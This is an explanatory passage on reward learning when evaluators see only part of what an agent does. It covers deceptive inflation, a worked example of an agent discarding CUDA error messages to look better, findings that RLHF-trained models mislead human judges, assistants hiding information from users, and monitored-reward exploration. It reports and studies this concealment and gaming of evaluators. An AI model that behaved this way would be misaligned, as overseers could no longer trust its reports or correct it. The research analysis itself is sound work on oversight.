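If $\vec{s}\,'$ stays fixed while $\vec{s}$ varies, the learned return equals $G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = (BG)(O(\vec{s}))$ plus a constant, where $G_{\text{obs}}$ is how good a run looks to the evaluator. Training then maximises the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, written $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, instead of the true average return $J(\pi)$. The same holds for direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

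Suppose the cleaning robot's owner values toys in the cupboard at 10, toys in the bin at −10 and toys left on the floor at 0. When a photograph shows a clear floor, the owner is 90% sure that the toys are in the cupboard, and so values the result at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. The robot can always put the toys in the bin, but the cupboard door jams one time in ten and the toys stay on the floor. The owner's ratings therefore average 8 for using the bin and 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 for using the cupboard. Training favours the bin, although the true averages are −10 for the bin and 9 for the cupboard.

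The owner can't solve this by answering the comparisons differently. Lang and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure that drops the logistic rule and lets the evaluator choose in any way. The learner has to give every clear-floor photograph the same value. If that value is higher than the value of toys on the floor, the bin scores best because it clears the floor every time. If it is lower, leaving the toys where they are scores best. Unless the two values are exactly equal, no set of answers makes the cupboard the best choice.

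### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure the evaluator's mistake about a run with two quantities, the overestimation error $E^+$ and the underestimation error $E^-$:

$$E^+(\vec{s}) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) - G(\vec{s})), \qquad E^-(\vec{s}) = \max(0,\; G(\vec{s}) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s})).$$

A bar over either symbol denotes its average over the runs a policy produces. The robot that uses the bin has an average overestimation error of 18, because its runs look worth 8 but are worth −10. The robot that uses the cupboard has an average underestimation error of 1.8, because nine in ten of its runs look worth 8 but are worth 10.

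Two definitions then compare a policy with a reference policy, usually the truly best one:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error is higher than the reference policy's and it also looks better, so that $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher.
- A policy shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is lower than the reference policy's but it is truly worse, so that $J$ is lower.

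Deceptive inflation doesn't require any intention to deceive, only that training favours behaviour that leads the evaluator to overrate the result. Overjustification leaves the evaluator better informed, but it can harm the result by more than the information is worth. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser. Spending fifteen minutes on last week's work would leave time to plan the next steps. If the student spends the whole hour on it, the adviser is better informed, but the student gets less out of the meeting because there is no time left to plan.

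Their central theorem assumes deterministic observations. Take a policy that is best according to $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not according to $J$, and compare it with a policy that is best according to $J$ but not according to $J_{\text{obs}}$. The policy that RLHF selects must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short:

1. On any run at most one of the two errors is above zero, so $E^+ - E^- = G_{\text{obs}} - G$. Averaging over runs gives $\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$.
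2. The selected policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the truly best policy and a lower $J$, so the gap $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is wider for the selected policy.
3. By step 1, a wider gap requires a higher average overestimation error, a lower average underestimation error, or both. Together with the differences in $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $J$, these are the two definitions.

The theorem does not estimate how often training goes wrong or how serious the consequences are. Its categories are also looser than their names suggest. The robot that uses the bin meets both definitions because it avoids the cupboard runs that the owner undervalues, but it would not ordinarily be described as justifying itself too much. Both definitions also compare one policy with another. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the selected policy is the best and still looks better than it is, and others in which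 it is poor and looks worse than it is.

### A hidden error message

In one of their worked examples, an agent installs software while the evaluator reads the log. The agent first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on graphics processors. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also make the install command discard any error messages by adding an instruction to it. If the installation then fails, the evaluator loses a further $r$, because they dislike hidden failures. A successful installation leaves a message in the log either way.

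A log that shows only the driver could therefore mean that the agent stopped, or that it failed and hid the failure. Let $p$ be the probability that the installation succeeds, and $p_H$ the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure after seeing such a log. If $p$ and $p_H$ are both 50% and $r = 1$, the values are as follows.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True value | How it looks |
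|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| installs CUDA with a normal log | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| installs CUDA and discards error messages | 3 | 4.5 |

Training selects the policy that discards errors, which is deceptive inflation. A visible failure looks worth −4, and a log that mentions only the driver looks worth $1 - p_H(5 + r)$. Hiding failures therefore pays whenever

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5 + r}.$$

With $r = 1$, training favours concealment unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure of a hidden failure. With $r = 5$, where the evaluator dislikes concealment more strongly, that threshold falls to 50%.

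Very suspicious evaluators cause a different problem, called overjustification. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the driver, and the evaluator's suspicion is 90%. Stopping is worth 1, but the evaluator values it at −4.4 because they take the short log as a sign of a cover-up. Trying the installation with a normal log is worth −2.5, and the evaluator also values it at −2.5, so training selects it. The agent then attempts an installation that will probably fail, merely to show that it isn't hiding anything.

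No level of suspicion would have made the agent stop. Discarding errors always looks better than stopping, by $p\,(10 + p_H(5 + r))$, because it produces either the same short log or a visible success. When the chance of success is between zero and one third, stopping is actually the best policy, but standard RLHF can't find it.

### A silent success

In the other example, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as no installation. The agent can turn on detailed logging, which shows that the installation succeeded but produces a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. Compared with skipping NumPy, a success with the default log is worth 5 more, a success with the long log is worth $5 - r$ more, and a failure is worth 1 less.

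If the installation succeeds half the time and $r = 1$, the default installation is actually best, with an average gain of 2 over skipping. Let $p_D$ be the probability the evaluator assigns, on seeing a short log, to NumPy being installed. To the evaluator, skipping then appears to gain $5p_D$ and the detailed log appears to gain 1.5. Training therefore selects the detailed log when $p_D$ is below 0.3 and skipping when it is above 0.3. An evaluator with $p_D = 0.9$, for example, credits the agent for an installation it never attempted. Training never selects the default installation, because it appears to gain only $2.5p_D - 0.5$, which is always less than the apparent gain from skipping.

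Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by training on a simulated evaluator's choices. In the CUDA example the behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts, and in the NumPy example it did so in all but four of the settings they tried.

### A learner that knows what the evaluator saw

The standard learner goes wrong partly because it has the wrong model of its evaluator. Lang and colleagues therefore gave a learner both the log the evaluator read and the exact belief $B$ the evaluator formed from it. They also gave it the choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of different runs, fitted a reward to those probabilities and computed the best policy for that reward. They did this for four settings, all with $r = 1$.

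| Setting | Truly best | Standard RLHF | Learner that models the evaluator's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | normal log | discards errors | discards errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | stops | normal log | stops |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 90% trust | default log | skips NumPy | default log |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 10% trust | default log | detailed log | default log |

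The better-informed learner found the best policy in three of four cases, and standard RLHF found it in none. In each case, all ten training runs gave the same policy. But Lang and colleagues attribute the better-informed learner's success in the CUDA case with high suspicion to luck. The feedback in both CUDA cases was compatible with several objectives, and the learner happened to pick a harmless one only in that case.

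### What feedback can't settle

$B$ can be written as a matrix with a row for each sequence of observations and a column for each run. Multiplying it by a list of returns gives the value of each sequence. Some changes to the returns leave all these values the same, so the changed objective fits the same feedback. For instance, if the evaluator thinks two lookalike runs are equally likely, raising one run's return by 7 and lowering the other's by 7 changes none of the values. The set of all such changes is the *kernel* of $B$, written $\ker B$.

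Not every change in the kernel is possible, because a return has to be a sum of rewards for individual states. Let $\Gamma$ be the matrix that turns a reward function into a return function. Its *image*, $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$, is the set of returns that some reward function can produce. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function $\tilde{G}$ leads to exactly the same choice probabilities as the true one if and only if

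$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma,$$

for some constant $c$. The constant doesn't matter, because it shifts every policy's value equally. They call the intersection $\ker B \cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma$ the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, perfect knowledge of the evaluator's choices determines the objective. If it contains anything else, even unlimited comparisons leave a set of objectives among which the feedback can't decide. This result, unlike the theorem about deceptive inflation, also covers random observations such as the town's acoustic alarms.

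Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot now thinks, on seeing a photograph of a clear floor, that the toys are equally likely to be in the cupboard or the bin. The owner would value the photograph at the average of 10 for the cupboard and −10 for the bin, which is 0. An owner who values the cupboard at −10 and the bin at 10 would give the same feedback, as would one who values them at $x$ and $-x$ for any number $x$. The feedback determines only the average of the two values, so even a learner with a perfect model of this owner may conclude that toys belong in the bin.

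A learner that allows for the owner's limited view may even do worse than standard RLHF. Suppose the owner wants the toys left out and dislikes the cupboard and the bin equally, at −5 each. Standard RLHF values a clear floor at −5 and correctly leaves the toys alone. The other learner could settle on 5 for the cupboard and −15 for the bin, which also average −5, and start putting the toys in the cupboard. To prevent this, it would need a further rule, such as a cautious one, for choosing among the compatible objectives.

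In the CUDA example, the ambiguity comes from the successful runs, which leave the same log whether or not the agent discarded errors. The feedback therefore determines only the average value of the two kinds of success. A learner can assign a high value to succeeding with errors discarded and a low value to succeeding without discarding them. It then has an incentive to discard errors, even though its model of what the evaluator saw is exactly right.

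The NumPy example has no ambiguity, although a skipped installation and a silent success look the same. The evaluator can recognise three other runs for certain: stopping at once, trying NumPy first and failing, and installing Python and then failing at NumPy. All runs have the same length and there is no discounting, so the rewards of the individual states cancel in the following sum:

$$G(\text{Python, skip}) = G(\text{Python, fail}) - G(\text{fail at once}) + G(\text{stop at once}).$$

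The feedback determines every term on the right-hand side, and therefore the value of skipping. It also determines the value of a short log, which is a known mixture of skipping and silent success, so we can calculate the value of silent success. This assumes the return is a sum of state rewards, but Bowling and colleagues' axioms show that some ordinary goals cannot be written this way.

### When the assumed beliefs are slightly wrong

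A small clue can also remove an ambiguity. Suppose the owner sometimes hears a noise that might be the cupboard door, and on those occasions believes that the toys are in the cupboard with probability 80%. A clear floor with the noise then looks worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and a clear floor without it still looks worth 0. Let the unknown values of the cupboard and the bin be $x$ and $y$. A learner that knows both beliefs can solve

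$$0.5x + 0.5y = 0, \qquad 0.8x + 0.2y = 6,$$

and it obtains the correct values, $x = 10$ and $y = -10$. Lang and colleagues have a similar example in which two hidden states look alike but tend to last for different lengths of time. The delay before the next informative observation changes the evaluator's belief, and the change is enough to tell the two values apart.

However, nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Suppose the noise raises the owner's belief only from 50% to 51%, so that a clear floor with the noise looks worth 0.2. If the learner assumes 49% instead of 51%, the equations give $x = -10$ and $y = 10$, so an error of two percentage points swaps the values of the cupboard and the bin.

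Lang and colleagues prove that such errors stay under control if they are small enough. Assume that there is no ambiguity and that the assumed belief matrix differs from the true one by at most $\rho$, measured by the matrix norm. For small enough $\rho$, the return function that the learner infers satisfies

$$\lVert \tilde{G} - G \rVert \le \rho \cdot \lVert G \rVert \cdot Q(X, Y), \qquad Q(X, Y) = XY\,(12XY^2 + 1).$$

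Here $Y$ is the norm of the belief matrix restricted to the realisable returns, and $X$ becomes large when two rows of that matrix are almost the same, which happens when the clue is poor. With a 51% clue, the theorem applies only to errors up to about 0.000025, but the error that swapped the cupboard and the bin was about 0.028. Removing the ambiguity in theory is therefore of limited use unless the observations also lead to clearly different beliefs.

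### How realistic is this evaluator?

Partial observation doesn't mislead an evaluator on average if the evaluator knows the agent's exact policy and how the environment works, and reasons by Bayes' rule. In that case, $J_{\text{obs}} = J$. The evaluator still overrates some runs and underrates others, but the errors cancel. An owner who knows that the robot always uses the bin would value a clear floor at −10, and wouldn't need the photograph to judge the policy. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic, since someone who knew that much could compute the policy's value directly.

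Real evaluators may be close to this ideal at first and become less accurate as the robot changes. The owner's 90% confidence that the robot used the cupboard could have been accurate for the robot that produced the first photographs. Training on the owner's judgements then makes the robot use the bin more often, but the reward model still applies the old 90%. New comparisons help only if the owner learns about the change, which the photographs don't show.

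Real evaluators also have no belief about the full state of a computer or a house. Lang and colleagues suggest that a practical model should describe people's expectations about the few features that matter to them, such as whether an installation worked. Those expectations differ from person to person, and someone would have to estimate them. Real people don't follow the logistic choice rule either, but Lang and colleagues regard it as a generous assumption and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

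Their model also leaves out what the agent tells people. Observations in the model depend only on the state, but an assistant that manages someone's savings may simply report that the savings are growing. The client's observations then include claims that the agent chose.

### People whom trained models misled

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had real people judge models' answers, with only a few minutes for each. After RLHF, people approved more of the answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct (the false positive rate) rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long passages and 18 points for programming problems.

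These results fit the theorem's arithmetic. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and evaluators are always sure of their verdict, the average overestimation error is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. The average underestimation error is the share that are correct but rejected. When approval rises and correctness doesn't, evaluators must be accepting more wrong answers, rejecting fewer correct ones, or both. Wen and colleagues found a clear rise in accepted wrong answers, but no comparable fall in rejected correct ones. The evaluators mainly lacked time, so their feedback was weak rather than partial in the strict sense. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the effect may well differ in size for current ones.

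### When the learner misjudges the hidden state

In Lang and colleagues' analysis, the evaluator is uncertain about the state and the learner misreads the evaluator. The learner may also be uncertain about the state. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, June 2026) analyses a learner that sees only observations and actions. To interpret a comparison, the learner has to infer the probable states in each run, which it does using Bayes' rule and an imperfect model of the environment. The labels follow the beliefs that the correct model would give, so the evaluator in this analysis makes no systematic mistakes.

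The four-square corridor from Kaelbling and colleagues shows how reconstruction errors can build up. After two moves, the correct probabilities for squares 1, 2 and 4 are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. A learner that uses 0.8 instead of 0.9 as the probability that a move succeeds gets 0.20, 0.27 and 0.53. It puts 0.10 of the probability on the wrong squares after one move and 0.20 after two.

Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the expected belief error stays below a fixed limit if the environment mixes strongly enough. Let $\kappa_P$ be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states under the same action, and $\kappa_\Phi$ the smallest overlap between the observation distributions of any two states. The condition is

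$$\alpha = (1 - \kappa_P)(4 - 3\kappa_\Phi) < 1,$$

and the error that the imperfect model adds at each step then accumulates to at most $1/(1-\alpha)$ times its size. With overlaps of 0.8 and 0.5, for instance, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the multiplier is 2. The corridor fails the condition, because an agent on square 1 and an agent on square 4 can't reach the same square in one move. As the authors acknowledge, the condition can be too strict for environments that are nearly deterministic, which would include many software tasks.

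Their bound on the error in the learned reward has roughly the form

$$\text{error} \lesssim \frac{A}{\sqrt{N}} + C\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $\varepsilon$ bounds the average belief error along a run, and $A$ and $C$ depend on the problem. Four times as many comparisons halve the part of the bound that comes from random variation in the labels. They do nothing for the part that comes from wrong beliefs, which shrinks only if the learner gets a better model of the environment. Simulations on synthetic data behaved as the bound predicts.

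This upper limit on the error is very loose because $A$ contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible return. If a run has ten steps and each reward lies between −1 and 1, that factor is about 485 million. The result helps identify which errors more data can remove, but it can't be used to decide how many comparisons a project should collect.

### When a helpful assistant shows people less

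In the examples so far, agents hid things because hiding them raised a score. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) asked whether an assistant with exactly the same goals as its user would ever hide anything from that user. In an *assistance game*, a human and an AI assistant share one reward function, but only the human knows it. In a *partially observable* assistance game, each may also see things the other doesn't.

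They call an action *observation-interfering* if the assistant could have taken another action with the same effect on the state and the same immediate reward, but which would have given the human a strictly more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if a person could produce the second from the first without knowing the state, perhaps by adding randomness. Deleting lines from a log is a simple case, because anyone with the full log could delete the same lines.

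An assistant that shares the user's goals often has good reason to reveal errors. In one example, it is about to install CUDA with logging switched off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment yields −0.5 on average, so the user is better off not running it and getting 0. If the assistant switches logging on first, the user runs the experiment only when the installation has succeeded, and the average rises to 0.5. In RLHF the log is used only to produce a rating, but here the user relies on it to make a decision, and the assistant benefits when that decision is good.

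Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant without private information never needs to interfere if the human responds optimally. They also find three reasons why a perfectly well-meaning assistant might interfere.

**Passing on what only the assistant knows.** A user asks for a list of available CUDA versions and will install one from the list. Only the assistant knows which versions work with the user's other software, and it can influence the choice only by removing versions from the list, so its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones. Each deletion on its own destroys information, but a user who knows the policy learns from the shortened list which versions are compatible. The paper therefore also defines interference for whole policies, and proves that there is always an optimal pair of human and assistant policies that avoids this kind of interference. If the assistant can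 send messages freely, it doesn't need to delete anything. But in practice, messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

**Finding out what the user wants.** A user choosing between two computers for a job cares a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics processors, but little about the brand of its ordinary processor. Both available machines have only ordinary processors, so with an honest display the user's choice would reveal only the weak preference. The assistant can make one of them appear to be a graphics machine, watch the choice and use what it learns to schedule later jobs. This reason to interfere disappears if the two can communicate freely in both directions. It is also the most troubling of the three, because a user who believes the display ends up with a false belief about the machine they chose. Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather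 than deception because a user who knew the assistant's policy could still form accurate probabilities, but the user in this example does not know the policy.

**Making a decision easier.** A user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which setting is better. Suppose the user follows the logistic choice rule with $\beta = 1$. With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average, and the user picks it 98.2% of the time, for an expected value of 3.93. With the manual, the user picks the better setting 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7 but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, for an expected value of 3.86. The summary's advantage is small and depends on the choice rule, under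 which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. The calculation leaves out the effort of reading a long manual, which would be a more familiar reason to prefer the summary.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products, over 30,000 trials per setting. Each product's value was the sum of two random numbers. The user saw one, the assistant saw the other for some of the products, and the assistant could hide products from the user. When the assistant had no private information, each additional hidden product lowered the average result. As it gained private information, hiding more products became worthwhile, up to the point where hiding removed too much of the user's information. When the user chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five products, so that the assistant made the choice.

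A designer who discovers that an assistant has hidden something therefore can't conclude from this alone that its objective is wrong. The designer could give the assistant an easy way to explain itself and see whether it keeps hiding things. According to the theory, an assistant should then no longer need to hide things to pass on private knowledge or find out preferences, while one that hides failures to get a better rating would still gain from doing so. But an assistant that hides details to make a decision easier would also continue, so the test can't distinguish between these last two motives.

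## Weak and rare feedback, and what more checking buys

An evaluator who could see everything relevant may still give poor feedback, because each judgement is hasty or because nobody checks most cases. Money helps with both problems, but when the judgements are hasty, the obvious way to spend it, on more labels of the same kind, is often a poor choice.

### Close comparisons and hidden differences

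In Xing's attention model, a near-even vote can mean either that the true difference $\Delta$ is small or that it is large but the attention multiplier $\beta$ is low. The multiplier measures the fidelity of one comparison. The model comes from the economics of rational inattention, in which people stop looking into a question once further information costs more than it is worth to them, and $\beta$ equals one divided by the cost of information.

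Suppose there is no default lean, and the only open question is which option is better. Xing proves that a test with at most a probability $\alpha$ of getting this wrong needs at least

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}$$

independent labels, where $\delta$ is the size of the true difference. Give the two forty-page contracts a true difference of 4, and a reader with ten minutes a multiplier of 0.05. For a 5% chance of error, the bound is 81 readers, and a simple majority vote takes about 270. If the readers paid a tenth of the attention, both numbers would rise a hundredfold, to 8,100 and about 27,000.

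The same square helps the designer when readers give more attention. Suppose a reader with four hours has a multiplier of 0.5. That reader picks the better contract 88% of the time, and a majority of three such readers picks it 96% of the time. Three slow readings take 12 hours in total, compared with 45 hours for 270 quick ones.

Even this comparison overstates how well the quick readers do, because it assumes that their mistakes are independent and that they have no bias. If a tidier layout gives the worse contract an advantage of 0.3 in log-odds, the net log-odds of a reader picking the better one are −0.1. Each reader then picks it only 47.5% of the time, and adding readers makes the majority more likely to choose the worse contract. Showing the contracts in random order cancels a bias towards whichever comes first, but not a bias towards a tidy layout.

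The difference between close and hidden pairs also matters for *active learning*, in which a program chooses which comparisons to get more labels for. Under the standard choice rule, near-even pairs are the most informative. But in Xing's model, the information in a label is proportional to $\beta^2$, so a pair may be near-even because its labels carry almost no information. More labels on such a pair help little until the labelers read more slowly or have better tools.

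Timing the evaluators may help to tell the cases apart. Xing analysed an older experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size, as people averaged 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the largest differences. The strength of the link between difference and choice also varied sixfold from person to person. It's unclear how much of this applies to contracts, where a reader who never reaches page 31 may answer quickly and confidently.

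### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

If attention varies from pair to pair, a reward model can learn the wrong ranking from votes that are all correct on average. Xing's example has three items with true values of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. B and C might be two drafts of the same contract, so a reader spots the differences at once, while A has a different structure and is hard to compare with either.

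| Pair | True difference | Multiplier | Log-odds for the better item | Share choosing it | Difference in fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52% | −0.07 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52% | 0.27 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.33 |

A standard reward model gives each item one score and treats the log-odds as differences between scores. If A is 0.1 above B and B is 0.5 above C, then A should be 0.6 above C, but the votes put it only 0.1 above, so no three scores fit all the votes. With equally many votes on each pair and log-odds this small, the best fit spreads the discrepancy of 0.5 evenly, moving each difference by about 0.17, which puts A below B. The easy comparison with C has made B look much better than it is. The reversal also occurs with majorities of 60%, 60% and 88%, and collecting more votes only makes the fit converge on the wrong order.

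With three items, a designer could go by the majorities, but a reward model needs numbers because it has to score outputs that nobody has compared. The model could allow for different multipliers, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes earlier methods that vary the multiplier with the annotator's expertise or the type of feedback. The paper criticizes these methods for ignoring which responses are being compared. In this example, one reader's multiplier ranges from 0.05 to 0.5, so a single multiplier per reader would change nothing. Giving every pair its own multiplier and default allows too much flexibility, because Xing proves that any ranking then fits the votes, which is an extreme case of ambiguity.

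Xing looked for the same inconsistency in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. If one score per model explained the votes, the log-odds around any loop of models would sum to zero, apart from sampling noise. The part that no set of scores could fit made up 4.2% of the total squared log-odds. In votes simulated from the best-fitting scores, this share averaged 2.5%, and it reached 4.2% in under 1% of simulations.

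This is good evidence against a single score per model, but only weak evidence for inattention. The votes come from many prompts and voters, so loops can arise if one model is better at code and another at poetry. The misfit is also small, about 0.003 bits per vote, and counting ties as half a win for each side weakens the result (p = 0.06).

### A monitor that sometimes returns nothing

Rare feedback is easier to reason about than weak feedback if each piece is accurate. Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that the agent sees a reward at every step. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, dropped that assumption. Their model adds a *monitor* to the environment, a separate process with its own states, actions and rewards. At each step the environment generates a true reward $r^E_t$, and the monitor shows the agent either that number or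 a blank, written $\bot$. The agent's objective counts the true rewards whether or not it sees them, together with whatever the monitor charges:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\left(r^{E}_t + r^{M}_t\right)\right].$$

When a supervisor goes home, the agent stops receiving rewards, but its task stays the same. Unlike in a POMDP, the agent knows the state but may not know its reward.

*Optimism*, one of the field's standard ways of exploring, fails when the agent sees blanks instead of rewards. An optimistic agent assumes that any action it hasn't properly tested is excellent, tries it, and lowers its estimate if the reward is lower than expected. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives the example of a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts near the left end and sees a coin's value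 only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. It takes the left coin without pushing the button and sees a blank, so its high estimate doesn't change. The right coin looks equally good but is further away, and the button has a known penalty, so the agent keeps taking the small coin forever.

The best policy in this corridor is to walk to the large coin without touching the button. But an agent can learn this only by touching the button at some point and taking the penalty, which looks like a mistake by its own estimates. Parisi and colleagues therefore separate exploring from seeking reward. Their agent regularly heads for the state-action pair it has tried least, regardless of that pair's estimated value, and does so less often as it gains experience.

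They tested this in small grid worlds with a coin worth 1, distracting coins worth 0.1 and five kinds of monitor. One monitor hid non-zero rewards at random half the time, without any penalty for observing. The other four subtracted 0.2 for each step of observing and, depending on the monitor, required the agent to ask, push a button, find the one available expert or enter a sequence of correct actions. Over 100 runs per setting, only their method found the best policy in the large majority of runs across all the worlds and monitors. Optimism did very well in deterministic worlds with every reward visible, but it settled on poor policies even with the random monitor.

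*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) bounds the number of steps on which its algorithm behaves noticeably worse than it should. The bound grows in proportion to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward, and the paper shows in a simpler setting that essentially no algorithm can avoid this dependence. A tenfold drop in how often the agent sees a reward therefore requires about ten times as much experience, while a tenfold drop in attention requires a hundred times as many labels. The difference comes from the assumption that the monitor is truthful, which lets the agent recognise when a reward is missing. Careless labels are harder to handle because they look just like careful ones.

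### Actions whose reward nobody ever sees

Some rewards remain unobserved however long the agent explores. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) classifies problems by how much the observable rewards reveal about which policy is best. A problem is *solvable* if some policy is best under every reward function consistent with what the agent could ever observe, and *unsolvable* otherwise. It is *hopeless* if every policy is best under some consistent reward function, for instance because the monitor never shows any reward.

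Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm handles unsolvable problems by assuming the worst. In their illustration, going right leads to a snake, going up leads to gold bars, and going left leads either to a snake or to a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent never sees which. After enough attempts, it assigns the left turn the lowest possible reward and takes the gold, even if the treasure is there. This policy is *minimax-optimal*, meaning it does best in the worst case that fits the observations.

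An agent that was this gloomy from the beginning would never investigate rewards that are merely hard to see. The algorithm therefore sets aside some episodes for trying to observe missing rewards, and keeps an upper limit on the chance that another attempt will succeed. After $n$ attempts and $n$ blanks the limit is

$$1 - e^{-c/n},$$

where $c$ sets the level of confidence. With $c = 3$, which corresponds to 95%, the limit is 5.8% after 50 blanks and 2.0% after 150.

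In one test the agent had to reach a treasure worth 1, passing up gold worth 0.1 and avoiding a snake and several squares with an invisible penalty of 10. It learned to avoid the invisible penalties even when the monitor, once switched on, showed rewards only 5% of the time. This took far longer than with a reliable monitor. Telling the agent in advance how the monitor worked cut the number of steps by about 30%. Across 48 benchmark problems, the algorithm beat Parisi and colleagues' method on 43 and tied on five.

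Assuming the worst about unseen results works well here because the agent can instead choose actions whose results it will see. But suppose some of the town's pipes run under a railway where nobody may dig. A pessimistic agent would not see the result of a clamp there, a sound repair or leaving the pipe alone, so it would give all three the lowest score. Pessimism then gives it no reason to choose one over another.

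### Filling in the blanks

A designer who expects missing rewards also has to decide how the learning program should treat them. Mohammedalamen and Bowling compared three methods using a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a grid. The reward is 1 for watering a dry plant, -1 for overwatering, -0.2 for spilling on the floor, and -0.2 for each step on which the robot asks for monitoring. When the program counted missing rewards as zero, watering a dry plant appeared to earn nothing without monitoring and 0.8 with it, and the robot learned to ask for monitoring all the time. When the program skipped steps with missing rewards, the robot learned to ask only when watering. The third program trained a reward model on the visible rewards and used its predictions at every step. Its robot soon stopped asking and watered the plants well, which was the best policy.

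The same approach can get good results on problems that are formally unsolvable. When the monitor covered only the left half of the room, the robot's observations could not rule out that watering plants on the right was harmful. But its reward model generalized from the plants on the left to those on the right, and the robot earned about as much reward on the right as on the left.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put cacti in the unmonitored half, with a penalty of 1 for watering one. The robot watered them about as often as the ordinary plants, although its input distinguished the two, and it never learned that watering cacti was penalized.

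As a remedy, they trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. They repeatedly drew ten of these models and trained the policy against the average of the five most pessimistic, or against the single most pessimistic. In a room with new kinds of plant in the unmonitored half, the ordinary robot watered one new kind about four times per episode, though this varied a lot between runs. The cautious policies watered it about a fifth as often, and watered familiar plants 16% to 30% more often. Some of the new plants might have needed water. The method depends on the reward models disagreeing about unfamiliar cases, so it won't make a robot cautious if all 500 have learned the same false resemblance.

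### Auditing the pipes

In all these experiments the objective includes the rewards the agent doesn't see, but the town's computable objective penalizes a clamp only if inspectors find it. For such an objective, it's important to calculate how likely the checks are to reveal a problem and how large the penalty must be to deter one.

Suppose each repair has a 2% chance of being a clamp, and the inspectors dig up repairs at random. The chance that 50 digs find no clamp is $0.98^{50}$, or 36%. With 150 digs it is $0.98^{150}$, or 5%.

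| Share of repairs that are bad | No bad repair in 50 digs | In 150 digs | In 300 digs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 78% | 47% | 22% |
| 2% | 36% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.5% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

After 50 clean digs, with no clamp found, the town can therefore be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of repairs are bad. After 150, the limit falls to about 2%. The same arithmetic gives the same limits for the agent that has seen 50 or 150 blanks.

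The calculation assumes that every dig reaches a repair, but the town's inspectors have so far chosen among all 10,000 pipes. If the agent has repaired 500 of them, one dig in twenty reaches a repair, and the chance that 50 digs find no clamp is 95%. If the inspectors used the repair bills to decide where to dig, each dig would be twenty times as likely to reach a repair, at no extra cost. The town should still dig up a few other pipes, since otherwise nobody would notice leaks that the agent left unrepaired.

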